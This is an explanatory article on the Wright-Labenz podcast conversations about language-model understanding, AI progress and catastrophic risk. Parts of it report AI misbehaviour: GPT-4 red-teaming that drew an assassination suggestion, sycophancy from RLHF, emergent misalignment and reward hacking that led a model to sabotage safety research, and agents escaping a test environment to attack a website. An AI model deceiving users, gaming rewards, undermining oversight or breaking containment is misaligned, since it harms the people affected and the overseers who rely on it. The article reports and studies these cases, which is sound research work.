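# Robert Wright and Nathan Labenz on AI progress and risk: their Nonzero podcast conversations

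## Who are Wright and Labenz, and which conversations did they record?

Robert Wright is an American journalist and author who publishes the Nonzero newsletter and hosts a podcast of the same name. Nathan Labenz is an entrepreneur who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, and who tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 months before its release. They recorded three long conversations for Nonzero, in March, August and November 2024. They discussed whether language models understand anything, how dangerous AI might become, whether companies should release their models for anyone to modify, and where a race between the United States and China would lead. Wright asked most of the questions, but he also had firm views, especially on foreign policy, and by November he was doing much of the arguing.

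### Robert Wright

Wright has written for The New Republic, Time and The Atlantic. In 2005 he co-founded Bloggingheads.tv, a site where pairs of writers debated by video, according to the episode notes in *The Wright Show*, Ubook's directory entry for his podcast. His newsletter takes its name from *Nonzero*, a book he published around the turn of the century. The term comes from game theory. In a zero-sum game, such as poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, but in a non-zero-sum game both players can gain or both can lose. Wright argued in the book that non-zero-sum encounters have largely shaped human history, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune profile, *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*. He approaches AI the same way, looking first for dangers that rivals share.

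His other recurring theme is "cognitive empathy". The notes to *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 conversation on The Cognitive Revolution, define it as understanding adversaries' perspectives well enough to play non-zero-sum games with them. It does not require feeling their pain or liking them.

Wright was under contract for a book on cognitive empathy in 2023 when he began experimenting with GPT-4. He told Lichtenberg that he gave the model a layered story about a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end. It answered "schadenfreude", and Wright concluded that the model could put itself in another person's position. One apt word is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but the episode turned his attention to AI. At the end of the March 2024 recording, he told Labenz that he was writing a book from "a cosmic perspective". The book, *The God Test*, came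 out on 23 June 2026. According to the summary in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, it treats AI as a threshold in the history of evolution that people will cross safely only with new international governance and a wider moral outlook.

Wright was covering AI as early as 1983, when he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who championed neural networks when few others did. In the article that followed in 1984, he assumed that people would first have to work out how the mind handles meaning and then build that understanding into machines. Instead, developers of modern systems train a network to predict text, and the network forms its own internal way of representing what words mean. Wright now opens *The God Test* with this mistake. He also wrote Time's cover story on the chess computer Deep Blue, and in 2010 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the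 best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. According to Nonzero's episode list for early 2024, he hosted the AI researcher Nora Belrose and the AI critic Gary Marcus in the weeks before he first recorded with Labenz.

### Nathan Labenz

Labenz founded Waymark, a company that uses AI to make video advertisements cheaply enough for small businesses. He gained access to GPT-4 through the company. He told his co-host Erik Torenberg in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* that Waymark had been an OpenAI customer for at least a year, and that it joined a customer programme called the Innovation License in early 2022. In August 2022 he started work as a "red teamer", someone who attacks a system on its maker's behalf to find its faults. OpenAI drew on about 50 academics and experts over six months,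 according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). Labenz used a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Labenz had told this story publicly well before he told any of it to Wright's audience. He discussed his testing in May 2023 on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, he released a fuller account that included his contacts with the board in 2022. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with its own podcast, then released a two-episode interview with him.

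Labenz calls himself an "AI scout". He stepped back from running Waymark to spend his time finding out what AI systems can do, across every field he can follow. He explained on 80,000 Hours that people know so little about existing systems that much of what they expect in the future is already here. He preferred questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a model can do a given job, and saw progress as a series of many small thresholds. He watched for thresholds such as a model deceiving its own user, a general-purpose model making a discovery no human had made, and a model showing persistent goals of its own. He was just as interested in how AI could be used. For example, he said Detroit, where he lives, could have AI search its case files for residents who qualify for benefits they are not getting.

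As a scout, Labenz offered better evidence about the present than about the future, and he was open about this. He told Wright in August 2024 that one has to establish "what is" before deciding what to do about it, and that even the first task was confusing. He also had a stake in AI. His company depended on these models, advertisers paid for his show, and he told Wright in March that he loved the technology and used it every day. But he had also risked his credibility by taking his worries to a supplier's board, which few enthusiasts do. He later co-authored the paper *Emergent Misalignment*, on how training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave broadly. He calls himself its "least valuable co-author".

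### The episodes and where to find them

The conversations are scattered because the two podcasts make money differently. Nonzero publishes the first part of many episodes for free and reserves the rest, called "Overtime", for paying subscribers. The Cognitive Revolution relies on sponsors, so Labenz can release everything for free, and his site publishes transcripts. With Wright's agreement, he cross-posted the material to his own feed.

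Wright's *The Open Source AI Question* (2024) had a public part of just over an hour and a paid Overtime. Labenz's feed released the Overtime two months later as "Part 2", on 15 May according to Metacast's *The Open Source AI Question* (2024), a podcast directory entry. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Open Source AI Question* has a full transcript, but it begins with the Overtime. Nonzero's page has a chapter list for the public hour but no transcript, so the recording is the only source for what either man said in that part. The chapters run from what "open source" means in AI, through the secrecy around training data, to the case for and against open release and the chance of a government crackdown.

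Wright's *Understanding AI "Understanding"* (2024) has no paywall, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Understanding AI "Understanding" with Robert Wright of Nonzero Newsletter & Podcast* has the full text. For Wright's *AI and the China Question* (2024), Nonzero again put the second part behind a paywall. Labenz published both parts together as *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* on The Cognitive Revolution, so the two titles refer to the same conversation.

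| Episode on Nonzero | Recorded | Released | Length | Public and paid parts | Where the text is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Open Source AI Question" | 13 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 | Public part 1:02:01; Overtime 48 minutes as reissued | First part public; Overtime paid on Nonzero, free on The Cognitive Revolution | Overtime: The Cognitive Revolution, "Part 2". Public part: chapter list only |
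| "Understanding AI 'Understanding'" | 6 August 2024 | 13 August 2024 | 1:56:54 | All public | The Cognitive Revolution, same title |
| "AI and the China Question" | 26 November 2024 | 27 November 2024 | Public part 1:10:39; about two hours in full | First part public; Overtime paid on Nonzero, free on The Cognitive Revolution | The Cognitive Revolution, "Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?" |

The transcripts need some care because they were made by software and contain errors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, appears as "Amade", and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo appears as "Cocatello". In the August transcript, "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models, becomes "stochastic parents". Some speaker labels are also wrong, as in the August transcript, where both sides of the opening greeting are attributed to Wright.

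A clone of Labenz's voice read the introduction to the March Overtime because he was away at a Google event. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, had written the text. Speaking in the first person, the clone told listeners that Labenz argues that today's models are not inherently power-seeking. In the conversation itself, Wright presses the point that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, while Labenz dwells on how training might produce unintended goals. The introduction is therefore not a reliable source for quoting Labenz.

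Nonzero's episode lists from 30 March to 30 December 2023 include several interviews about AI but none with Labenz. He and Wright talked again after 2024, recording "Using AI to Fight Cancer" on 3 December 2025. Nonzero released the two-hour episode free six days later. It is largely about how each man used chatbots during a serious illness, Labenz during his son's and Wright during his own. They switched roles in June 2026, when Labenz interviewed Wright about *The God Test* on the day it went on sale.

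### A generalist questions a specialist

At the start of the August episode, Wright said he valued Labenz's podcast but understood perhaps 65 per cent of it on a good day, because Labenz usually talks to engineers and founders who need no explanations. He proposed to ask the "dumb questions" and bring the discussion down to a level "where mortals can understand it". Labenz replied that he would try to flag which points were well established and which were his best guesses.

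When Labenz mentions an experiment or uses jargon, Wright tends to stop him and restate it for lay listeners, or offers his own version and asks whether it is right. Labenz answers with worked examples and many qualifications. This makes the conversations unusually easy to follow and reveals steps in his reasoning that a talk among insiders would leave out. However, Labenz quotes figures and findings loosely, from memory and with few references, so any study he names is a better source for its results than his account of it.

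Wright's questions are seldom neutral, and many are arguments. Labenz sometimes responds to only one point in them, but this does not mean he agrees with the rest.

By November, Wright was the more expert of the two on some of the topics they discussed. He had written a newsletter article about AI companies' dealings with the American military and sent it to Labenz, who had been making his own notes on the growing hostility to China among AI specialists. Labenz had already said in his introduction to the August episode that he was "by no means an expert" on US-China relations and expected his position to keep changing. His statements about China therefore deserve less weight than his account of what AI models do.

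Neither man set out to defend the opinions they criticised most often. The August conversation grew out of a debate Labenz had on his own show with Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who thinks people overrate AI and opposes most regulation of it. Wright and Labenz spent the early part of their talk working out what Casado had meant, without Casado there to correct them. In November they did the same with Amodei's support for American limits on China's access to advanced chips. Labenz tried to present the other side fairly both times, but listeners hear it only second-hand.

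### Four terms

The speakers usually say "open source" for what is more precisely called **open weights**, the release of a model's trained numbers, or weights, so that anyone can run and modify it. Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment* distinguishes the training software, the weights and the training data, and a developer can release one without the others. Unlike ordinary source code, which a programmer can read to see what the program does, weights are a very long list of numbers, and having them isn't enough to tell how the model works or what text it learned from.

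Reinforcement learning from human feedback (**RLHF**) trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. In the March Overtime, Labenz described two ways to collect the ratings. Raters either choose between two answers side by side or score one answer from one to seven. With both methods, the model learns to give answers that raters like, and these can be wrong.

**Alignment** means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. RLHF is one technique for it. The term refers to the aim, whether or not anyone has achieved it.

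**AGI**, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a skilled human can do at a computer. Definitions vary. Labenz paraphrased OpenAI's as something that can do "basically everything humans can do", though he acknowledged that one could quibble with the details. Wright called the term "sometimes vaguely defined", and Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend a good deal on which definition the forecaster uses.

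## What did Labenz think AI models could understand and do?

Labenz's debate with Martin Casado, which prompted the August 2024 conversation, was about what language models learn from text. Casado ran large physics simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory before he became an investor, and he sees a model as a machine that reproduces the statistical patterns in its data, or "distribution in, distribution out". In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, he said that a model trained on text therefore learns the structure of text, and that this "has nothing to do with underlying meaning".

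Casado didn't think the patterns were trivial. He argued that the world is complicated at every scale, and that people have spent thousands of years reducing it to manageable words. They came up with "tree", for example, but could have divided the same stuff into branches and leaves, or counted a whole grove of aspens as one tree. Text is predictable because people have already done this simplifying. A model can recover their simplifications, much as a compression program exploits repetition in a file, but Casado saw no way for it to use them to reconstruct the world they describe.

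He also had a more practical objection, which was that the world is "heavy-tailed", meaning that most of the different situations that can arise are rare, even though a few common ones make up most of what happens on a given day. A helpdesk chatbot that handles 90 per cent of requests can still leave staff to deal with half of the distinct problems, because most of the requests it handles are password resets. Labenz asked whether an assistant in 2027 would be able to take an invitation to an event in New York and book the flight and hotel. Casado guessed that such agents would get about 80 per cent of the way, and that companies would then redesign their websites so that agents could do the rest.

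Labenz could be right about one of these claims and wrong about the other, because a model might represent the world accurately and still fail on rare cases.

### Wright's case against the Chinese Room

Wright recognised an older argument in Casado's. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. Chinese speakers post questions through the door. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply the rules prescribe, and posts it back. His replies make sense to the people outside, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer can't come to understand anything merely by running a program, because a program handles the form of symbols (syntax) without their meaning (semantics).

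Wright called this argument "dead, dead, dead" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Understanding AI "Understanding"*. He started with the insult "stochastic parrots". A parrot can repeat a sentence but can't paraphrase it. To paraphrase, a system has to connect "car" with "automobile", which requires some way to represent what the words mean. Language models do this by giving each word a position in a space. Wright asked listeners to picture a graph of animals, with speed along the bottom and lethality up the side. Tigers are high on both, while tarantulas are high on one and low on the other. Similar animals end up close together, so an animal's position carries information about it. A language model uses thousands of dimensions instead of two and learns the positions in training.

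Searle also held that understanding requires intentionality, the property of being about something in the world. Wright thought newer models had this too, because they can name an apple when someone shows them one. He partly agreed with Casado, accepting that a text-only model lacks the connection to real apples that is part of human understanding.

Searle had answered this in his original paper, where he considered a version of the room with a camera attached and replied that the camera would only send the man more symbols to look up. Wright's case therefore depends on his own definition of understanding, which is "processing information in broadly the way human brains are processing information" when people have the experience of understanding. Under this definition, the machine need not have any experience itself. Searle's argument starts from what the man in the room can tell about his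 own understanding, so Wright has partly changed the question. Researchers can investigate Wright's version, but the answer depends heavily on how "broadly" is interpreted, and Wright acknowledged that nobody yet knows how brains represent the meanings of words.

Labenz was more cautious. When Wright asked whether text-only models lacked a connection to the world, he began his answer with "I have no idea". He also doubted that understanding an apple requires recognizing one by sight, since a bat might identify an apple by echo, which no person can do, and perhaps has a way of knowing that people lack. He thought that if a robot could do enough in the world, there would be little basis for saying it didn't understand. But he warned against assuming it was just like a person, and was happy to use a word other than "understanding" for what it had.

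This is a looser standard than Wright's, since a machine could meet it while working nothing like a brain. But if success at tasks is the only test, saying that a model "understands" adds nothing to a list of the tasks it can do. Labenz also wanted evidence of how models produce their results, and he gave most weight to experiments in which researchers changed something inside a model and watched what happened.

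### Changing a fact and turning up a concept

In one of Labenz's examples, researchers had altered a trained model so that it associated the basketball player Michael Jordan with a different sport. The change held however the user worded the question, and the model still associated Larry Bird and Magic Johnson with basketball. Labenz credited David Bau's laboratory without naming a paper, but his description fits ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

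ROME treats one grid of weights in the middle of the model as a lookup table. The input for "Michael Jordan" acts as a key, and the grid turns it into a value that leads later layers to "basketball". The researchers search for a value that makes the model answer, say, "baseball" instead, then add a correction to the grid so that the same key produces the new value. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that this correction is the product of one column of numbers and one row, so the grid's output barely changes for inputs that have little in common with the row.

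Meng and colleagues tried this on thousands of facts in two models. Ordinary retraining of one model, GPT-J, taught it every new fact but corrupted nearly 90 per cent of its answers about neighbouring subjects. ROME's edits still worked when the wording changed, and they mostly left other subjects unaffected. That is hard to explain unless the model stores Jordan's sport in a way that doesn't depend on any particular sentence. These results don't prove that the researchers found where the model had stored the fact, because *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between locating a fact and editing it.

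Golden Gate Claude was a more public demonstration. In May 2024 Anthropic found an internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthened it, and let people talk to the altered model for 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. Wright told listeners that if you asked it how to spend ten dollars, it would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in his own *Golden Gate Claude* that its first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

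Anthropic first had to find the pattern, which was difficult because a model has far more concepts than places to put them. Between one layer of computation and the next, everything the model has worked out so far sits in a single array of numbers. Labenz put the usual length at 4,000 to 16,000. With one number for each concept, the model would soon run out. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explained in *Scaling Monosemanticity* how they recovered millions of concepts from such an array:

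1. They ran text through Claude 3 Sonnet and recorded the array halfway through the model for each token, a word or part of a word.
2. They assumed that each concept is a direction in the space these numbers define, meaning a particular mixture of many numbers. A space of 8,000 dimensions has only 8,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Concepts on such directions interfere with each other only slightly, so the model can pack in many more concepts than it has numbers, as long as it uses few of them at a time.
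3. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each array *x* as a sum of directions: *x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … Here *b* is a fixed starting point, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature.
4. They penalised this network for errors in the rebuilt array and also for the total strength of the features it used. The penalty on strength pushes almost every *f* to zero, so the network has to account for each array with a few features that it can reuse elsewhere.

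The largest autoencoder could represent 33,554,432 features and used fewer than 300 of them on an average token. About 65 per cent were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million that were. This probably explains why Labenz told Casado there were thirty-odd million features and told Wright more than ten million. The rebuilt arrays accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the originals, so the features may have missed up to 35 per cent of it.

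The researchers then checked when each feature was active. The bridge feature's strongest responses were almost all to mentions of the bridge. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. This correlation doesn't show that the feature affects what the model writes. Forcing the feature on during a conversation about pelicans tests whether it does. If the bridge then turns up in the answers, the feature must be influencing them, though forcing it on strongly could still exaggerate its role in ordinary use.

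When Labenz raised this, Casado replied that the experiment had found structure, which was "very different than meaning", and that he fully expected models to recover concepts that people had put into text. Golden Gate Claude doesn't refute him, because it shows that the model has a usable concept of the bridge but not how that concept relates to the bridge itself. The same feature also responds to photographs of the bridge, which is better evidence against him because it links the word to the bridge's appearance.

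### Can a model surpass the people it learned from?

Wright then raised what he thought might be Casado's best point. Even a model that understands what it reads has read only text written by people or by machines imitating them, so it might become as smart as the smartest human but no smarter.

Labenz replied that this would be enough to transform society. He told the joke about two men running from a bear, one of whom stops to put on running shoes because he only has to outrun the other man. A model with human-level judgement would still read and write far faster than any person, and Wright had already pointed out that people could copy it without limit.

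He also doubted that the ceiling existed. AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself. Other systems predict the folded shape of a protein from its sequence, which no person has learned to do by eye, and by 2024 an AI model was producing the best ten-day weather forecasts. Some of these systems were also evidence against Casado's view that predicting the world requires simulating it step by step. Older programs calculated the forces on a protein at every stage of folding. A neural network predicts the shape from the sequence with much less computation, so it must have learned some kind of shortcut.

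Casado also replied to these examples, saying that games and molecules obey fixed rules and that a system that masters one such field won't then solve a different problem. Labenz agreed that the systems were narrow. In November, however, he described how general models might get past the ceiling in the same way. A model that writes code can run it and check immediately whether it works, and a model that proposes experiments can learn from the results. He expected such feedback to make models superhuman at coding, designing experiments and generating hypotheses.

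Later results in mathematics have supported his view. GPT-4 struggled with high-school problems. Labenz noted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is AI Stalling Out?* that by autumn 2025, models from several companies had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard test, had risen from about 2 per cent to about 25 per cent in roughly a year. He also mentioned a report that a model had taken days or weeks to solve a problem set by the mathematician Terence Tao, on which leading mathematicians had spent 18 months, though he hadn't yet studied the report. Narrow scientific models were advancing too. A group at MIT had used models built for biology to create antibiotics that attack bacteria in a new way and work against drug-resistant strains, and Labenz wanted a crash programme to get them to patients.

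AI's ability to do research is harder to test, because it can take a long time to find out whether an idea was good. Labenz's favourite example in 2025 was Google's AI co-scientist, which broke the scientific method into steps and had a model work through them for days. It proposed the right answer to an open question in virology, which scientists had already confirmed in the laboratory but not yet published.

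The evidence on AI doing AI research was more mixed. Labenz said in the October 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI had tested its models on code changes its own research engineers had made. Earlier models could make only a few per cent of these changes, while the reasoning model o3 could make about 40 per cent. Labenz assumed these were the easier ones. GPT-5, which followed a few months later, did little better. Making a change an engineer has already chosen is also easier than deciding what to investigate, so the result does little to settle Casado's doubt about whether skills carry over from fields with clear rules to messier ones.

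### Weaknesses, agents and AGI dates

By November 2024 Labenz was comparing AI with human experts on a slide he called the "tale of the cognitive tape", after the table of two boxers' measurements shown before a fight. On an early version, AI won on breadth and human experts won easily on depth. About eighteen months later he judged that AI had largely caught up on depth, and he had to think of new dimensions on which people still led. He told Wright in The Cognitive Revolution's November episode that models were much easier to trick than people. They also failed to "break frame". A model stuck on a software problem would keep trying versions of the same fix, when a friend looking over your shoulder would suggest restarting the computer. He expected AI companies to close most of these gaps.

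The slide records one well-informed user's judgement, and he added new categories when people no longer outperformed AI in the old ones. It is more useful as a list of unsolved problems than as a measure of overall ability. Those problems can still make a model unfit for a job. For example, an office agent that reads very well is a liability if it follows instructions in a malicious email.

The slide was in effect a checklist for the "drop-in knowledge worker", an AI that takes over a computer and does ordinary office work. Labenz's impression was that most people at the Curve, a Berkeley conference he had just attended, expected one to arrive. They thought AGI might come as early as 2025, would most likely come in 2027, and would probably come by 2030. Many thought that if it took longer than that, it could take a good deal longer, because the delay would mean they had misunderstood something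 basic. The attendees were self-selected, and Labenz's impression was not based on a poll.

Less than a year later, some people thought progress had stalled. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users, and the writer Cal Newport had argued in the New Yorker that language models were no longer getting much better. Labenz replied in *Is AI Slowing Down?* (Labenz and Torenberg, 2025), which Casado's own firm posted that October. He shared Newport's worry that students were using AI to avoid thinking, but said this was a separate question from whether the models were improving.

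Labenz thought developers had found a cheaper way to improve models than making them bigger, which was to train them to reason. Size still helped, since the very large GPT-4.5 answered about 65 per cent of the questions on a test of obscure facts, against about 50 per cent for the o3 generation of models. But reasoning training was bringing faster gains, and GPT-5 relied on it. He also thought OpenAI had botched GPT-5's launch. The software that was supposed to send hard questions to the stronger model was broken, so many people's first answers came from the weaker one.

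To judge the progress of agents, Labenz relied on the research group METR, which estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time. GPT-5 had reached about two hours, though a 50 per cent success rate is far from dependable. If the task length doubled every four months, he reckoned, it would reach two days in a year and around two weeks in two years. METR's slower estimate, a doubling every seven months, would give less than seven hours after one year. By late 2026 the best agents could often complete software jobs that take a skilled programmer a day or longer, so his faster projection was at least roughly right.

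In another METR study, experienced programmers who used AI tools in early 2025 thought they were working faster but were actually slower. Labenz discounted this result, saying that the study had tested the tools where they were weakest, on large, mature programs that the developers already knew intimately, and that most of the participants were new to the tools. These are fair limits on the finding, though Casado also expected AI to struggle with work that depends on unusual, specialised knowledge. Labenz's own test showed how uneven the models were. He would show them a photograph of a noughts-and-crosses game in which one player could force a win, and only the newest ones sometimes identified this.

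GPT-5 led Labenz to think that AGI in 2027 was less likely and that 2030 was as likely as before. He used those years as his range, taking 2027 from Amodei and 2030 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The earliest date he had heard at the Curve was 2025, which passed without AGI on any demanding definition. In an interview that his firm, a16z, has republished, Casado argued that debates over AGI often obscure better questions about how technology creates value.

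In August 2024 Labenz had also suggested that robots could settle the argument about meaning. If a machine could act competently in the physical world, it would be hard to say that the machine had no connection to that world. Google already had a robot that would fetch a bag of chips on request and pick it up again if someone knocked it away. Labenz said there would be "quite good robots" if roboticists had two more years. By October 2025 he was impressed by machines that crossed rough ground and stayed upright after a flying kick, but he still wouldn't have let one near his children, and he expected factories to get them first. His prediction had been too vague to be clearly wrong. The robots had improved more in balance than in the reliability a household needs.

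His most technical forecast concerned the transformer, the design behind almost all language models. A transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation to process. A newer design, the state space model, keeps a running summary of fixed size, so each step takes the same amount of computation, but the summary loses detail. Labenz reported that mixtures of the two, with roughly one transformer layer for every ten state space layers, worked better than either alone. He predicted an era of hybrids with many specialised parts, and was pleased that researchers' tools for looking inside transformers seemed to work on state space models too. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), for example, applied one of these tools, ROME, to Mamba, the best-known state space model.

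Labenz hardly mentions hybrids in his account of later progress. In October 2025 he credited the progress of the previous five years to continued scaling and "relatively minor tweaks to the core paradigm". By then, models could handle about a hundred times as much text as the first public GPT-4. This was the main improvement he had hoped state space models would bring, but he didn't mention them as the cause.

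## How dangerous did Labenz think AI was, and what did he want done?

Labenz thought AI could end in catastrophe, but he also wanted far more people to use it. In March 2024 Wright asked him how seriously he took "doomer" scenarios, in which AI takes over and wipes out humanity. Labenz said it was fashionable in some circles to put the chance of doom at 10 to 90 percent, and that perhaps he should say "5 to 95 percent". Nothing he had heard made him confident of disaster or reassured him that it would be avoided.

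### Adding up unlikely disasters

Labenz had noticed that arguments about AI doom tend to get stuck on whether one scenario is plausible. A sceptic can't picture AIs taking over, so someone makes up a scenario. The sceptic finds it implausible, and the other person admits that he can't defend every detail. Labenz thought this missed the point, because any detailed story about the future is very unlikely. He preferred to add up the chances of all the stories, or in his terms, to take an integral over the space of possible futures.

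For example, suppose AI could destroy civilisation in 100 different ways, no two of which can happen together, and each has a 0.3 per cent chance. A sceptic could rightly call each one far-fetched, yet the total risk would be 30 per cent. If the average chance were 0.05 per cent, the total would be 5 per cent, and if it were 0.95 per cent, the total would be 95 per cent. Nobody can tell by intuition whether an odd story about the future has a chance of one in 2,000 or one in 100.

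The total is also too high if the stories overlap, or if they all depend on the same condition. If all 100 require an AI with lasting goals of its own, and there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone builds one, the total can't exceed 10 per cent however many stories people think of. Labenz was also adding up "super weird" futures, some of which he expected to be very good, so part of his total wasn't doom.

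Labenz's argument shows that a risk can be large even when every description of it sounds silly, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. His "5 to 95 percent" is best understood as an admission of ignorance, or what he called "radical uncertainty". Almost no evidence could prove such a wide range wrong, but it can still guide policy, since many people would accept burdensome precautions against even a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Informed estimates can also change a lot. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Labenz reported that the AI safety researcher known as Davidad had cut his estimate from around 70 per cent to under 5 per cent.

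### Would a machine want power?

Wright objected to Yudkowsky's scenarios because they seemed to treat the desire for power as part of intelligence. He argued that people seek power and status because of the path human evolution happened to take, and AI didn't take that path. He had heard Yudkowsky respond, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, to the suggestion that a model trained on human writing might pick up human ethics. As Wright remembered it, Yudkowsky said such training only gets the AI to pretend to be human. Wright wondered what could be doing the pretending, since before training "it was just nothing".

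Wright knew the usual reply, a thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI has a reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off, because both help it make paperclips, so it doesn't need an evolved desire for power. Wright's objection is therefore good against the claim that AI would have an inborn drive for power, but weak against the claim that it would seek power as a means to something else. Labenz made a similar point about the species that people have driven to extinction, mostly without setting out to harm them. People "just did our thing", and the other species couldn't survive the damage to their environment.

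The paperclip argument requires an AI that pursues a goal persistently. Much of Labenz's reply was about how a model might acquire a goal that nobody chose. He began by noting that developers train models instead of engineering them part by part, and he called all training "inherently lossy". For example, scientists don't quite teach their students everything they know, and a trained dog can still surprise its owner. Developers had made some progress in controlling what models say, but users kept finding ways round the restrictions.

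Models also develop abilities that nobody planned. In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a "sentiment neuron" in it, a single unit whose activation was high for positive text and low for negative text. They had not trained the network to detect sentiment, but tracking it improved the predictions.

Labenz thought RLHF might produce something similar. Human raters are inconsistent and disagree with one another, so a model could score better by learning what a particular person wants to hear, separately from what is true. Once it represents both, it can deceive people by telling them what they want to hear instead of the truth. Labenz didn't think models had reached that point.

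Wright partly accepted this. He noted that raters often judge whether an answer is offensive, and such questions may have no true answer to depart from. Labenz's analogy also has a gap, because the sentiment neuron helped the network do the task it was trained for. The neuron is evidence that training can produce unplanned knowledge, but not that it can produce a competing goal.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed. This later case gives some support to Labenz's worry about models pleasing people, but it doesn't show that the model had the true answer available and gave the pleasing one instead.

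*Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper that Labenz co-authored, describes another way training can go wrong. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and some said AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind it.

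Chasing rewards can have a similar effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tests also began to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

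These results support Labenz's claim that developers can't fully predict what training will produce. They are also compatible with Wright's view that a model's character comes from its training, since in each case the researchers could trace the bad behaviour to something in the training. This is mildly encouraging, because it gives developers something to fix, provided they notice it.

### Knowing ethics and acting on it

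Labenz was less pessimistic about whether models could understand human values. In August, on The Cognitive Revolution, he told Wright that Yudkowsky and others had originally worried about a goal-seeking machine that didn't understand human values at all, but that language models had turned out very differently. He thought Claude was easily in the top 1 per cent of partners for a debate about ethics.

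But he had also used a model that understood ethics and didn't act on it. The early version of GPT-4 that he red-teamed would do whatever he asked, and he described it as "purely helpful". It could argue as a utilitarian or attempt an argument in the style of Kant. Labenz told it that he was worried about the speed of AI progress and asked what he could do. He found its first suggestions too bland. When he pressed for something more radical, it eventually proposed the targeted assassination of people working in AI.

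Labenz tried to persuade Claude, which had been through further training, to help with a cyberattack. He said he belonged to the resistance in Myanmar and needed help knocking one of the military government's servers offline. When Claude refused, he appealed to its values of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and argued that the government was doing much more harm than the loss of one server would cause. Claude still refused. Labenz concluded that Anthropic had made it a "virtue ethicist", meaning that it holds to a certain character instead of adding up consequences each time.

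Wright inferred from the contrast that models acquire much of their behaviour late in training. Labenz agreed, and distinguished knowing many ethical frameworks from acting according to one. The comparison is suggestive, but the models came from different companies and received very different requests. Labenz also used only ordinary argument on Claude, and acknowledged that he hadn't tried the strange, sometimes nonsensical prompts that skilled jailbreakers use.

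His distinction also applies to more recent failures. In *Pick Your Poison*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz discussed an incident in which AI agents broke out of a test environment and spent days attacking a major website. Mowshowitz thought that if anyone had asked the model whether its actions served its user, it would have answered correctly within seconds, but it didn't consider the question during the attack. If he is right, better ethical knowledge wouldn't have prevented the attack, and a test that only questions a model about ethics could easily miss the danger.

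### Pinker's objection

Wright had also hosted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who was much less worried than Labenz. According to Labenz, Pinker considered an AI catastrophe very speculative and thought people should focus on more realistic dangers, such as climate change and nuclear war.

Labenz replied that the worst versions of those dangers are speculative too. He thought people could probably adapt to two or three degrees of warming, at considerable cost. He worried more about a possible sudden release of methane from the seabed or the permafrost, which might push the planet into a very different state. The chain of events leading to a nuclear war is well understood, but nobody knows whether a nuclear winter would follow or whether industry could recover. He supported the 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and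 nuclear war.

This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses AI risk only because it has no precedent. But the danger from nuclear weapons is less uncertain, because they exist and physicists know what they do, whereas in 2024 nobody had built an AI that could overpower humanity. Labenz put the burden of proof on those who say there is nothing to worry about. That may justify taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't settle how much to give up to avoid it, and Labenz said he had little confidence about how much. If someone could guarantee that the very worst wouldn't happen, he would be content to muddle through the rest, because he expected the benefits to outweigh the harms.

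### Use more AI, but scale it carefully

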